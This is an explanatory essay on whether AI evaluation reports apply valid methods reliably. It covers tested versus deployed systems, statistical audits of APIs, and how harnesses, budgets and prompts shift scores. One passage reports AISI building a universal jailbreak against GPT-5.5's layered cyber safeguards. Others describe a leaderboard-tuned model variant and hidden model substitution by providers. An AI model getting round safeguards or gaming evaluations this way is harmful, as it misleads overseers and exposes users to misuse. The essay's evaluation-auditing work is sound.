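# Whether AI evaluation reports reliably apply valid methods to specific systems and deployments

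## What it means to apply a valid method reliably

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do or how it behaves. Developers, government institutes and outside firms run these tests and publish the results in reports that regulators, customers and other researchers rely on. Much of the debate about these reports is about whether the tests are valid, for instance whether a set of exam questions measures reasoning. But a report can mislead even when the test is valid. The evaluator may run it on the wrong version of the system, lose part of the data without noticing, or use the score to draw a conclusion about users the test never covered.

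### The distinction in forensic science and in testing laboratories

*Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), clearly distinguishes a method's validity from its reliable application. A method has "foundational validity" if empirical studies have shown it to be repeatable, reproducible and accurate, at levels that researchers have measured and that suit the intended use. Such a method can, in principle, be reliable. "Validity as applied" means that the examiner did in fact apply the method reliably in the case at hand.

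DNA analysis shows why the second notion matters. PCAST found every step of the method sound for samples from a single person, and the chance that two people share a DNA profile is tiny. But laboratories mix up samples, contaminate them, misread results and misreport them, and PCAST warned that such failures may be hundreds of times more frequent than coincidental matches. Suppose one comparison in a million produces a coincidental match, and one in two thousand produces a false match through laboratory error. An innocent suspect then has about a one in two thousand chance of being falsely matched. Better laboratory practice would lower that risk far more than a better DNA method would.

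PCAST set two conditions for validity as applied. The examiner must have shown an ability to apply the method on samples with known answers, and must have applied it properly in the case at hand. Outsiders can judge whether the second condition was met only if they can see the procedures, results and laboratory notes. The examiner's statements must also stay within the evidence. An expert whose method gives one false positive in 50 may not imply greater accuracy, and the samples in the validation studies must be relevant to the case. For software that interprets mixed DNA, PCAST accepted the evidence for mixtures of three people in which the smallest contributor supplied at least 20 percent of the intact DNA, and asked for substantially more evidence beyond that. An analyst could therefore run the same program correctly on a five-person mixture and still get a result that lacks support.

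US federal courts similarly distinguish between a reliable method and its reliable application. In the U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023), which governs expert witnesses, paragraph (c) requires reliable principles and methods, and paragraph (d) requires that the expert's opinion reflect "a reliable application" of them to the case. Before December 2023, paragraph (d) required only that the expert had "reliably applied" them. In *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024), the reporter of the committee that drafted the change explains that judges should look at the opinion itself and, if it goes further than the method allows, conclude that the application was faulty. The reporter had given the committee a digest of case law in which forensic experts overstated their conclusions in about 25 percent of reported federal criminal cases.

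The official notes to the rule add two useful points. They quote an appeals court of 1994, for which any unreliable step makes testimony inadmissible, even a step that "merely misapplies" a reliable methodology. They also hold reliability to be a lower bar than correctness. A reliable application can still give a wrong answer through bad luck; what it promises is that the expert carried out the steps properly and claimed no more than they can support. (Psychologists use "reliability" more narrowly, for the consistency of scores over repeated measurements.)

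Testing laboratories, such as those that measure contaminants in food, work under the international standard ISO/IEC 17025, where this distinction becomes two duties, validation and verification. The Standards Council of Canada's *SCC Requirements and Guidance for Method Verification and Validation in Testing Laboratories* (2021) defines validation as ensuring that a method is fit for its intended use. Verification means ensuring that a particular laboratory can perform a method that others have already validated. A laboratory must validate any method it invents. Before it offers a test that uses an established method, it must verify that it can reach the method's documented performance figures on its own equipment.

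The standard also covers changes, in clauses that the Luxembourg accreditation body OLAS quotes in its *Guidelines for checking and validating test, calibration and medical biology methods* (2019). A laboratory must repeat the verification, as far as necessary, when the issuing body revises the method. It must do a new validation when it modifies a standard method or uses one outside its intended scope. Under the Canadian guidance, verification is enough for new equipment or new staff, but a different kind of sample calls for validation.

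AI evaluators sometimes do something close to verification. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, checked its set-up before publishing scores on SWE-bench Pro, a coding benchmark, by reproducing the figures that OpenAI had reported for its model GPT-5.4. This is good practice, but it is weaker than verification in a laboratory, where a chemist can often compare a result with a certified reference material whose true content is known. The Center could compare its results only with those from another organisation's run, and both runs could contain the same mistake.

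The table in the Canadian guidance requires full validation, not just verification, for a method that a laboratory takes from the scientific literature. Most AI benchmarks come from research papers, so by this standard an evaluator could not treat publication as proof that the method works. OLAS is more lenient and lets technical auditors decide whether a method from a journal counts as a standard one. No equivalent body has made that decision for AI as a whole.

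### Benchmarks, red-team protocols and the meaning of validity

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring the answers, which lets evaluators compare different systems on the same work. A red-team protocol is a procedure in which testers try to make a system fail or cause harm. It specifies who attacks, how, for how long, and what counts as a success. Both evaluation methods need a harness and a grader to produce a score. The harness is the software around the model during a test, including prompts, tools, memory, retries and control logic. The grader is the program, model or person that decides whether an output counts as a success. Changing the harness can change the score even when the model stays the same. Graders can also make errors that can't be detected from the total score.

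PCAST called a method objective if its written steps leave little or no room for judgment, and subjective if key steps depend on the examiner. A benchmark with an automatic grader is near the objective end. A red-team protocol that relies on human attackers is much nearer the subjective end, because a weak attacker and a strong one can follow the same written procedure and get very different results. PCAST wanted each examiner who uses a subjective method to be tested individually.

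Specialists in educational and psychological measurement usually define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a given interpretation of test scores for a proposed use. On this view, validity is not built into a test, though people speak of a "valid benchmark" as if it were. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) applies this definition to AI. It draws on the psychologist Samuel Messick, among others, and quotes Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl (1955): "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences."

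Their main example is GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which one developer has presented as a measure of graduate-level reasoning. A high score could support the claim that a system answers multiple-choice questions of this kind accurately. The same score gives less support to the claim that the system can answer specialised scientific questions in general, since real questions seldom come with four options, and least support to the claim that it has a general ability to reason. The further a claim goes beyond what the benchmark measured, the more additional evidence it needs.

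Pass marks raise the same problem. Salaudeen and colleagues, citing Gregory Cizek and Michael Bunch, point out that a claim can be invalid even when the property is measured perfectly, if the threshold for "pass" or "low risk" does not fit the context or the real consequences of a misclassification.

Denny Borsboom and colleagues, whom Salaudeen and colleagues cite as dissenters from this view, treat validity as a property of the test. They hold that a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and causes the differences in scores. For readers of evaluation reports, the dispute matters less than it might seem, because on either view someone must still justify basing a decision on the score. A "valid method" is therefore best read as shorthand for a method with evidence supporting a stated interpretation and use under stated conditions. An evaluator who works outside those conditions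 loses that support even if the test items stay the same, like the analyst with the five-person DNA mixture.

### From the claim to the report

Applying a valid method reliably means getting each step of an evaluation right. First, someone makes a claim about an AI system and chooses a method that bears on it. The evaluator then fixes the tested system, meaning the exact model version, settings, tools and safeguards under test, carries out the run and has the outputs scored. Next, someone infers from the scores how the deployed system, the one that users meet, will behave in its setting of use. The last step is writing the report.

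In an invented example, an airline puts a customer-service assistant on its website. The assistant consists of a commercial language model, a page of instructions from the airline, a filter on outgoing messages, and a tool that looks up and changes bookings. An evaluator tests it on a safety benchmark of 500 harmful requests about fraud, weapons and self-harm, each a single message in English. The benchmark is sound. Experts reviewed the requests, and its automatic grader agreed with human judges on nearly every reply in the validation study. The grader marks 490 of the assistant's replies as refusals, and the airline announces a score of 98 percent.

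An evaluation can go wrong before anyone runs a test. If the airline claims only that its assistant is "safe", no score can confirm or refute the claim, because nobody has said what the assistant is safe against. A test could check the claim that the assistant refuses at least 97 percent of plainly harmful requests from customers. Even a precise claim may need a different method. If the airline mostly fears that a stranger will talk the assistant into revealing another passenger's itinerary, the 98 percent score is accurate but doesn't address that risk, because none of the 500 requests tests for it.

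An evaluator might also test the wrong system. Suppose that the evaluator has no access to the website and sends the requests to the bare commercial model instead. The score then describes a model without the instructions, the filter or the booking tool, and it could be too high or too low. The filter might catch harmful replies from the bare model, while an instruction to satisfy the customer at all costs might produce new ones.

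Now suppose the evaluator tests the right system, but the server limits traffic during the run and returns 300 empty replies. The evaluator could fix this by rerunning those requests, but doesn't notice. The grader looks for harmful content, finds none in an empty reply, and counts a refusal. It works as it did in the validation study, but that study included no empty replies. Of the 490 refusals it counts, 300 are empty replies and only 190 are genuine. The report divides the ten harmful replies by 500 and gives a failure rate of 2 percent. Only 200 of the replies were real answers, so the rate is 5 percent, and the claim of at least 97 percent refusals no longer holds.

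Suppose instead that the test was run without error. The airline's customers write in a dozen languages and often argue with the assistant over twenty or thirty messages. The test used only single messages in English, so it can't show whether the result carries over to those conversations. If the airline's press release turns "refused 490 of 500 single-message requests in English" into "independently proven safe", the airline has made the kind of overstatement that the 2023 amendment to Rule 702 was aimed at.

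The benchmark was sound throughout, so even an expert could not have found the faults by studying its 500 requests. Every fault was in the choice of claim and method, the set-up, the logs of the run or the wording of the result.

### When the method itself is at fault

SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, shows the opposite case. Its tasks come from real software projects. The model receives a description of a problem and changes the code, and automated tests check whether the change works. In August 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented a subset of tasks, checked by human reviewers, that was meant to measure this ability more reliably. Eighteen months later the company stopped using the subset, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains.

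One reason was that some tasks were faulty. According to a summary on the blog Useful Machines, OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 did not consistently solve and found material flaws in the tests or problem descriptions of 59.4 percent of them. Some tests rejected code that worked. The 59.4 percent figure does not estimate the flaw rate for the whole benchmark, because flaws are more likely in problems on which a model struggled. The flawed problems number about 82, or 16 percent of the full 500, and the audit does not show how many of the 362 problems it did not cover have similar flaws.

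The other reason was contamination, the leak of test problems into models' training data. According to the technology news site The Decoder, OpenAI found that three leading models (Gemini 3 Flash Preview, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5) had memorised some of the original fixes well enough to reproduce them. The Decoder also noted that OpenAI may have a commercial motive, since a contaminated benchmark can inflate its rivals' scores.

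OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement, but later in 2026 it audited that benchmark too and withdrew its endorsement. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reported that many tasks were too strict, too vague or misleading as tests of a model because they came from real projects.

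With these tasks, even an evaluator who tested the right version with a faultless harness would have marked working code as wrong. The Center for AI Safety's reproduction of the GPT-5.4 figures remains fair evidence that its set-up matched OpenAI's, but it didn't test whether the tasks were sound. A defect in the method also affects every report that relies on the benchmark, while a mistake in applying it usually affects only one.

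It is not always clear whether a fault lies in the method or in its application. Contamination, for example, depends on both the test and the model, so problems that are a fair test for a model whose developer never trained on them can be a poor test for one that has memorised the fixes. Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, dropped SWE-bench Pro before OpenAI's audit because, as The Decoder reports, some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the stored record of past changes to the code. One could blame the benchmark for supplying the histories or the evaluator for leaving them accessible to the models.

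OpenAI could find broken tasks by reading the tasks and their tests, as could anyone else with a copy of the benchmark. But to find the airline's 300 empty replies, an auditor needs the transcripts of that particular run.

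## Whether the system tested is the system deployed

Anyone who applies a test result to a deployed system assumes that the deployed system matches the tested one in every respect that could change the result. A shared model name is weak evidence of this, because eight things have to match.

| What must match | What a mismatch can do to the result |
|---|---|
| Weights (the numbers a model learns in training) | Another version can have different skills, refusals and style, so no score carries over safely. |
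| Numerical precision | Hosts often store weights in fewer bits to save memory, which is called quantisation. Answers change, and accuracy can drop. |
| System prompt (the operator's standing instructions) | Instructions can make the model stricter or more compliant than it was in the test. |
| Reasoning setting | With more computation per answer, the model may solve tasks that it failed in the test. |
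| Tools | A model that can change bookings can do damage that a text-only model can only describe. |
| Retrieval data (documents the system looks up) | Outdated or malicious documents can cause errors that the test never produced. |
| Filters | A test without the filters overstates harmful output. A test with filters that users' version lacks understates it. |
| Later updates | Any of the items above can change after the test while the name stays the same. |

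How closely the tested system must match the deployed one depends on the claim. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released that April, describes a deliberate mismatch. OpenAI gave two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an extra version of the model that refused fewer requests about hacking and that ordinary users would never get. That version was suitable for measuring what the model could do if its safeguards failed, since refusals would have hidden some of its ability. But its scores don't measure how much help an ordinary user would get.

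Developers also test simplified systems because the full system is awkward to test. In one test, OpenAI took anonymised conversations with an earlier model, had GPT-5.5 write a new final reply to each, and estimated that about 0.056 percent of these replies might break the company's harassment policy. The test left out the filters that work alongside the model, so OpenAI expects the real rate to be lower. This is reasonable, but OpenAI also reports that such estimates sometimes have significant biases, so the real rate could still be higher.

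Tools are harder to reproduce. OpenAI wanted to know how GPT-5.5 would behave in its employees' coding sessions without giving it access to real systems, so it built a simulator that generated the tools' responses. It then showed another model pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. The model picked the real session 52.5 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. This is good evidence that the model couldn't reliably tell simulated sessions from real ones, but weaker evidence that GPT-5.5 would act the same way with real tools.

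GPT-5.5 Pro is the same underlying model as GPT-5.5, with extra computation running in parallel. OpenAI generally treated the safety results for GPT-5.5 as strong proxies for Pro, and tested Pro separately where it judged that the extra computation could materially change the risk. Applying a GPT-5.5 score to Pro therefore depends on OpenAI's judgment about which risks the extra computation affects.

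### The GPT-5.5 safeguards

When a claim is about safeguards, changing them creates a new system that needs its own test. OpenAI used several layers of safeguards to stop people from misusing GPT-5.5 for hacking. It trained the model to refuse clearly harmful requests. A fast classifier picked out conversations about cybersecurity, and a second model assessed the replies and blocked the riskiest ones. OpenAI could also restrict or ban suspicious accounts, and it gave verified security professionals more permissive access. Users of GPT-5.5 could therefore get noticeably different systems depending on who they were.

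AISI tested these safeguards before the release. According to OpenAI, AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a single attack that works on many different requests. It produced forbidden content for every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, including in sessions where the model used tools over several steps.

OpenAI then made several changes to the safeguards. AISI could not verify that the final configuration was effective because the version it received had a configuration issue. In its account, OpenAI does not explain what the issue was. It released the model without this verification, after its internal safety advisory group concluded that the safeguards sufficiently reduced the risks.

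OpenAI also ran campaigns with outside red-teamers, and it reported that the launch version blocked all the verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from those campaigns. But OpenAI describes AISI's test separately, so this result may not cover AISI's jailbreak.

The result is therefore strong evidence about the safeguards AISI broke, but it does not show how well the launched ones worked. The changes may have fixed the weakness completely, so the test does not prove that the released model was easy to jailbreak. AISI's involvement is not grounds for reassurance either, because AISI did not check the fix. OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing this, since readers would probably have assumed that AISI had.

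A simple check before the retest might have caught the problem. The developer could name a few harmless test requests that the new configuration should block and the old one would let through, and the evaluator could send those first. If any got through, both sides would know the version was wrong before the experts spent hours testing it.

### Llama 4 Maverick on a public leaderboard

A year earlier, Meta had advertised a score from a model it did not release. On 5 April 2025 it published the weights of Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download. Its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), cited a rating of 1417 on LMArena for an "experimental chat version". LMArena, also known as Chatbot Arena, is a public leaderboard that rates models by the votes of visitors, who enter a prompt, see replies from two anonymous models and choose the better one.

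The experimental version differed from the version people could download. A few days later, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised to please human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena also released more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons. *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (The Decoder, 2025) reported that the experimental version's replies in these comparisons were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons.

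LMArena then added the downloadable version. By 12 April it ranked 32nd, behind several older models, including GPT-4o, according to The Decoder. The rating of 1417 may have been accurate for the version Meta had labelled as experimental, but a developer choosing a model to download would have learned little from the rating.

The leaderboard's rules made such mismatches more likely. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that LMArena let a few developers test many variants in private and publish only the best score. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4. They also noted that nothing guaranteed that a model on the leaderboard matched the one in the public API, the interface that lets outside software use a model. Some of these researchers work at Cohere, which enters its models on the leaderboard, and they disclose this.

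Picking the best of many scores also inflates the result. If 27 variants were equally good and their measured ratings differed only through random, normally distributed error, the highest rating would be, on average, about two standard errors above the true value. Meta's variants presumably also differed in quality, so this calculation doesn't show how much of the 1417 rating was due to luck.

### How an outsider can test which model an API serves

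LMArena could settle the question because it knew which version it was running and could add the public one. Someone who uses a model through a company's API sees only its replies. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a standard statistical problem of testing whether two samples of replies could have come from the same model with the same settings. Their test has five steps.

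1. The auditor chooses the prompts. In the main experiments, Gao and colleagues used 25 snippets of Wikipedia text in five languages and asked the model to continue each one for up to 50 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).
2. The auditor collects one sample of replies from a reference, such as the published weights running on a trusted computer, and an equally large sample from the API. Gao and colleagues drew 250 replies from each, an average of ten per prompt.
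3. For each pair of replies to the same prompt, the auditor counts the positions at which both have the same token. This count is the similarity *k*. Pairs that answer different prompts get a similarity of zero.
4. From these similarities the auditor calculates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how far apart the two samples are.
5. The auditor works out how large the MMD would be by chance, by repeatedly drawing both samples from the reference. Gao and colleagues did this 1,000 times. If the API's value is larger than at least 95 percent of the chance values, the auditor concludes that the API's replies come from a different distribution.

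The formula for the MMD is:

MMD(P, Q) = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2 × E[k(p, q)]

Here p and p′ are two replies from the reference P, q and q′ are two replies from the API Q, and E is the average over all such pairs. In practice the auditor estimates these averages from the two samples, without comparing any reply with itself.

In an invented case with a single prompt, two reference replies agree at 12 positions on average, two API replies agree at 14, and a reference reply and an API reply agree at 10. The MMD is 12 + 14 − (2 × 10) = 6. If the API served the same model in the same way, all three averages would be about equal and the MMD would be close to zero.

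This test covers more than a comparison of benchmark scores would. Two versions of a model can get the same number of answers right and still write quite differently. Benchmark runs also often use only the model's most likely answer, whereas users usually get one sampled at random from its possible answers.

Gao and colleagues measured the test's power, the probability that it detects a real change. With ten replies per prompt, the median power was 77.4 percent against quantised models and models with a hidden watermark in their text. Power was much lower for the small change from 32-bit to 16-bit weights. The test could detect extra training on computer code even though the prompts came from Wikipedia. It also detected every swap between models from different families and about three quarters of the swaps between similar Llama models.

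They then applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's service for one model) from nine providers, all offering Llama models in the summer of 2024. To be fair to the providers, they flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the 32-bit and 16-bit reference weights. They also lowered the accepted rate of false alarms to 1 percent and repeated each test ten times. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven of the 31 endpoints failed. Perplexity's endpoints failed on every set of prompts, and one of them was about as far from the real Llama-3 8B as GPT-3.5-Turbo was.

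Quantisation, a watermark or a wrongly implemented sampling setting could cause an endpoint to fail the test, so a failure doesn't show that the provider swapped the model or that the service is worse. On a coding benchmark, endpoints with a larger MMD between them tended to differ more in accuracy, but the relationship was only moderate (R² = 0.39). Percy Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test. The paper discloses this connection. The team published its code, so others can repeat the audit.

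### Hidden substitution and ordinary differences between hosts

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a provider could save money by sending a random share of requests to a cheaper model, or by recognising benchmark questions and using the advertised model only for those. Providers may also reroute requests for practical reasons, for instance when one version is overloaded.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes another test, which ranks each reply from the API among replies that the auditor generates from the claimed model. If the API serves that model, every rank should be equally likely.

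Replaced models are also harder to detect because honest providers run the same model in different ways. They choose different temperatures (a setting for how random the replies are), add default system prompts or penalise repeated words, and they rarely document this. In *API-TAIL* (2026), the company TokenRhythm Technologies set the thresholds of the MMD test and the rank test high enough to tolerate these legitimate differences. Neither test then ever detected a provider that replaced the model in 10 percent of 200 requests. In a further check with ten replies per prompt, which is closer to the original design, the MMD test detected nothing even at 25 percent. The 77.4 percent from Gao and colleagues applies to an easier problem, in which the change affects every reply and the auditor knows the right settings.

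TokenRhythm's own method calculates how surprising each reply is under the claimed model, adjusts for any temperature shift across the whole batch, and counts the replies that remain extreme outliers. On 26 honest endpoints, it raised a false alarm at most 6.9 percent of the time. With 200 requests, 10 percent of them answered by a substitute model, it detected the substitution at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. But when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from the developer's own platform with ordinary user settings, the method never detected 10 percent substitution, even with 400 requests. These are a company's results for its own method, and independent researchers would need to confirm them.

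Outsiders don't have the weights of closed models such as GPT-5 to use as a reference, so they can only compare one API with another. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) tested "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to such models. It ran the MMD test on eight model configurations from three resellers, with the official API as the reference. One reseller's "GPT-5" and "GPT-4o-mini" gave replies that were statistically different from the official ones. This approach can detect when a reseller's API differs from the official one, but it can't show whether the developer still serves the version that an evaluator tested.

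Even without deception, the choice of host can affect a score. *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 endpoints for gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Their accuracy on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, ranged from 41.5 to 51.0 percent, a gap of 9.5 points. In the caption of the same table, *Token Arena* gives the gap as 12.5 points and attributes it to faster versions with 8-bit weights. The competition has 30 problems, so a 9.5-point gap is about three problems, and some of it may be chance. On a coding benchmark, the range was narrower, from 80.5 to 86.2 percent.

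Other comparisons found larger gaps. In *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026), the same model's accuracy on harder tasks differed by tens of percentage points between hosts, and a higher price did not predict better accuracy. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) reports that hosts also offer different context windows, the most text a model can take in at once. If a document is too long for a host's window, the system can't use all of it, but the difference matters little for shorter documents.

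The software that runs a model also affects its score. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) reports that changing only this software often shifted accuracy by several percentage points. The models' ranking stayed the same in 19 of 20 comparisons, so the effect matters most when two models have similar scores. Individual answers often changed more than overall accuracy did, presumably because newly right answers partly offset newly wrong ones. Evaluators should therefore name the host they used to test a model, and customers of another host should treat the score as an estimate.

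### What the tests miss, and how long a result lasts

Statistical tests of identity are poor at detecting changes to safeguards that rarely act. Suppose a provider removes a filter that blocks one in 10,000 ordinary replies. An auditor who collects 250 ordinary replies has only about a 2.5 percent chance of seeing one the filter would have blocked, and a single such reply would barely change the MMD. The API would almost certainly pass the test, even though the few people who ask for dangerous help would now receive replies that the filter used to block.

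The auditor could instead send requests that the filter should block. But a provider may notice them and put the account under stricter controls, as OpenAI does with some accounts that raise concerns about hacking. The auditor would then be testing a different system from the one most users get. This check works best when the provider agrees to it and leaves the auditor's account on normal settings.

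Text comparisons also reveal little about tools or retrieval data unless the prompts make the system use them. A pass is limited evidence even about the model itself. The similarity measure that Gao and colleagues use can miss real differences between two models, and *Real Money, Fake Models* warns that a pass doesn't certify that the provider is serving the model faithfully. Hardware attestation, in which a chip confirms which software is running on it, could provide stronger evidence.

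Updates limit how long any result is useful. AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview before its deployment, then received a newer checkpoint (a later saved version). AISI reports that the newer checkpoint did better on cyber tasks and was the first to complete both of the institute's simulated networks. The earlier results were correct for the checkpoint tested, but readers who relied on them would have underestimated the newer one.

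Updates can also affect comparisons between reports. When OpenAI compares GPT-5.5 with its older models, it uses the latest versions of those models and warns that their scores may differ slightly from the ones it published at launch. A reader who takes the GPT-5.4 score from one report and the GPT-5.5 score from another may be comparing versions that OpenAI did not test together.

It makes more sense to link each result to the parts of the system it depends on than to set a general expiry date for results. A general date would be hard to set because some systems change every week and others stay the same for a year. If the weights change, nearly everything needs to be retested. A new filter makes the old safeguard results obsolete, but not a measurement of what the model can do without filters. Changing the retrieved documents mainly affects the answers that rely on them. Testing laboratories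 follow a similar rule when a standard method changes.

Monitoring after release can show whether a result still holds. Before launching a related model, OpenAI found slightly worse results in an offline test of emotional reliance on the chatbot, though the difference was not statistically significant. An online trial of the same model showed no increase in undesirable replies. In *GPT-5.5 Instant*, OpenAI promises to keep monitoring and to investigate the disparities between its offline and online tests.

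Evaluators can make later checks easier by saving a few hundred replies to fixed prompts on the day of the evaluation, along with the exact settings. Gao and colleagues point out that an API's earlier replies can serve as the reference sample for the MMD test. Anyone with the saved replies could then run that test months later to check whether the model has noticeably changed, even if its weights are secret. To check the filters, the evaluator would also need to save prompts that the filters blocked that day.

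## How the settings of a run change the result

An evaluator who has exactly the model that users get must still choose a harness, a budget (which limits how long the model can work on a task), the wording of the prompts, sampling settings such as the temperature, and the computers that run the test. The score depends on all of these choices as well as on the model, and changing one of them can change the score by more than the gap between two rival models.

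### The harness

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, published two scores on the same day for GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI launched in September 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 percent with one harness and 99.9 percent with another.

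The harnesses differ mainly in what the model can remember. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and used compaction, which replaces the older parts of a long conversation with a summary.

The two scores also come from different reasoning settings, "max" for the 62.7 percent and "high" for the 99.9 percent. With both at "max", the Provider Adapter score is 98.6 percent, so the harness alone made a difference of 35.9 points. Even with reasoning switched off, Astra scored 96.7 percent with the Provider Adapter, so for this model and these games, memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning. At "max", the run cost about $17,300 with the Provider Adapter and about $26,100 with the Standard harness.

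OpenAI had complained about the official harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, therefore had to work out each game again before every move. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and switched on compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI was testing its own model and benefits from a higher score, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra support its explanation.

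ARC-AGI-3 is probably an extreme case, because a player that keeps forgetting what it has learned can hardly solve games of this kind. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 54 benchmarks, each model with two harnesses. After adjustment for benchmark difficulty, the range was 0.451 between models and 0.087 between harnesses, so the choice of model mattered about five times as much. But the models included small, cheap ones as well as the leading ones of the time. Leading models are often only a few points apart, so a harness effect of almost nine points could easily reverse their order.

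### The budget

*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes AISI's tests of seven models on two simulated networks, each of which takes many consecutive steps to attack. Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59 percent, and AISI saw no sign that performance was levelling off. The person running the model needed no special skill to get this gain. It is unclear from the abstract whether the 59 percent is relative or in percentage points.

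On other benchmarks, a larger token budget helps much less. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), also from AISI, measures the average gain from giving six models far more tokens than evaluators usually allow.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
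| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro (coding) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Performance on the two coding benchmarks improved little, partly because their usual budgets are already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the same two benchmarks by about 25 percent. On HealthBench, however, a budget about 600 times larger made almost no difference. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code. The FrontierMath figure is the least certain in the table because it comes from only 12 problems and the gain varied widely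 between models.

The number of attempts is also part of the budget, and its effect depends on the feedback the model gets after each one. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly and counted a task as solved if any answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the extra attempts added 25.2 points when the harness gave feedback on whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when it didn't. Whether such feedback is realistic depends on the task. A hacker usually finds out at once whether an attack has worked, but someone who asks a model a difficult chemistry question often has no way to check the answer.

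### Prompts and scoring rules

In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) examined whether such choices can change which of two models looks safer. They ran three small open-weight models on five benchmarks for properties such as truthfulness, social bias and needless refusals. For most benchmarks they used 48 configurations, combining four prompt templates, several sampling settings, different numbers of worked examples in the prompt and two scoring rules. They chose settings that researchers or common evaluation software already use.

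For each pair of models, they then calculated how often the less common verdict occurred:

flip rate = min(N₊, N₋) / C

Here N₊ is the number of configurations in which model A scores higher, N₋ is the number in which model B does, and C is the total number of configurations. The rate is 0 if the order never reverses, and it can't exceed 0.5. On TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, the rate for the least stable pair was 0.479, which means that 23 of the 48 configurations reversed the more common order. On XSTest, which measures needless refusals, the three models appeared in all six possible orders.

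Some of these reversals happened because the two scoring rules measure different things. One scores the answer the model writes, while the other compares the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. But prompts alone also changed some verdicts. Li and colleagues report results for the 12 configurations that score by probability, which differ only in the template and the number of worked examples. On ToxiGen, a test about hate speech, 5 of the 12 contradicted the more common verdict for one pair, while none did on TruthfulQA.

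The flip rate doesn't measure how large the differences were, so two models can have a high rate even if every gap between them is tiny. Li and colleagues tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, with weights compressed to 4 bits, and don't claim that the same rates hold for larger models. Their results show that an evaluator can reverse a safety ranking by switching between ordinary settings, but not how often this happens in published rankings.

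Software packages can also implement the same benchmark differently. Li and colleagues ran one model through three widely used packages with nominally the same settings, and its scores differed by 21.7 points on TruthfulQA and 22.7 points on BBQ, a test of social bias. Each package drew its own 300 questions, but random differences between samples would usually explain only a few points. The scores probably differed mainly because the packages score different things. For example, one compares the probabilities of the full answers, and another compares the probabilities of the letters A to D.

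Evaluators ran into this problem in 2023 with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects that was then a standard benchmark. Different implementations of the exam gave the same models clearly different scores, again because some compared answer letters and others compared full answers. People who quoted "the MMLU score" of a model often didn't know which implementation had produced it.

### Sampling and repeated runs

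Even with identical settings, a model can solve a task in one run and fail it in the next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified from three models with two harnesses. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run was picked, and setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation. An evaluator who ran each task only once therefore has little basis for claiming a two-point improvement.

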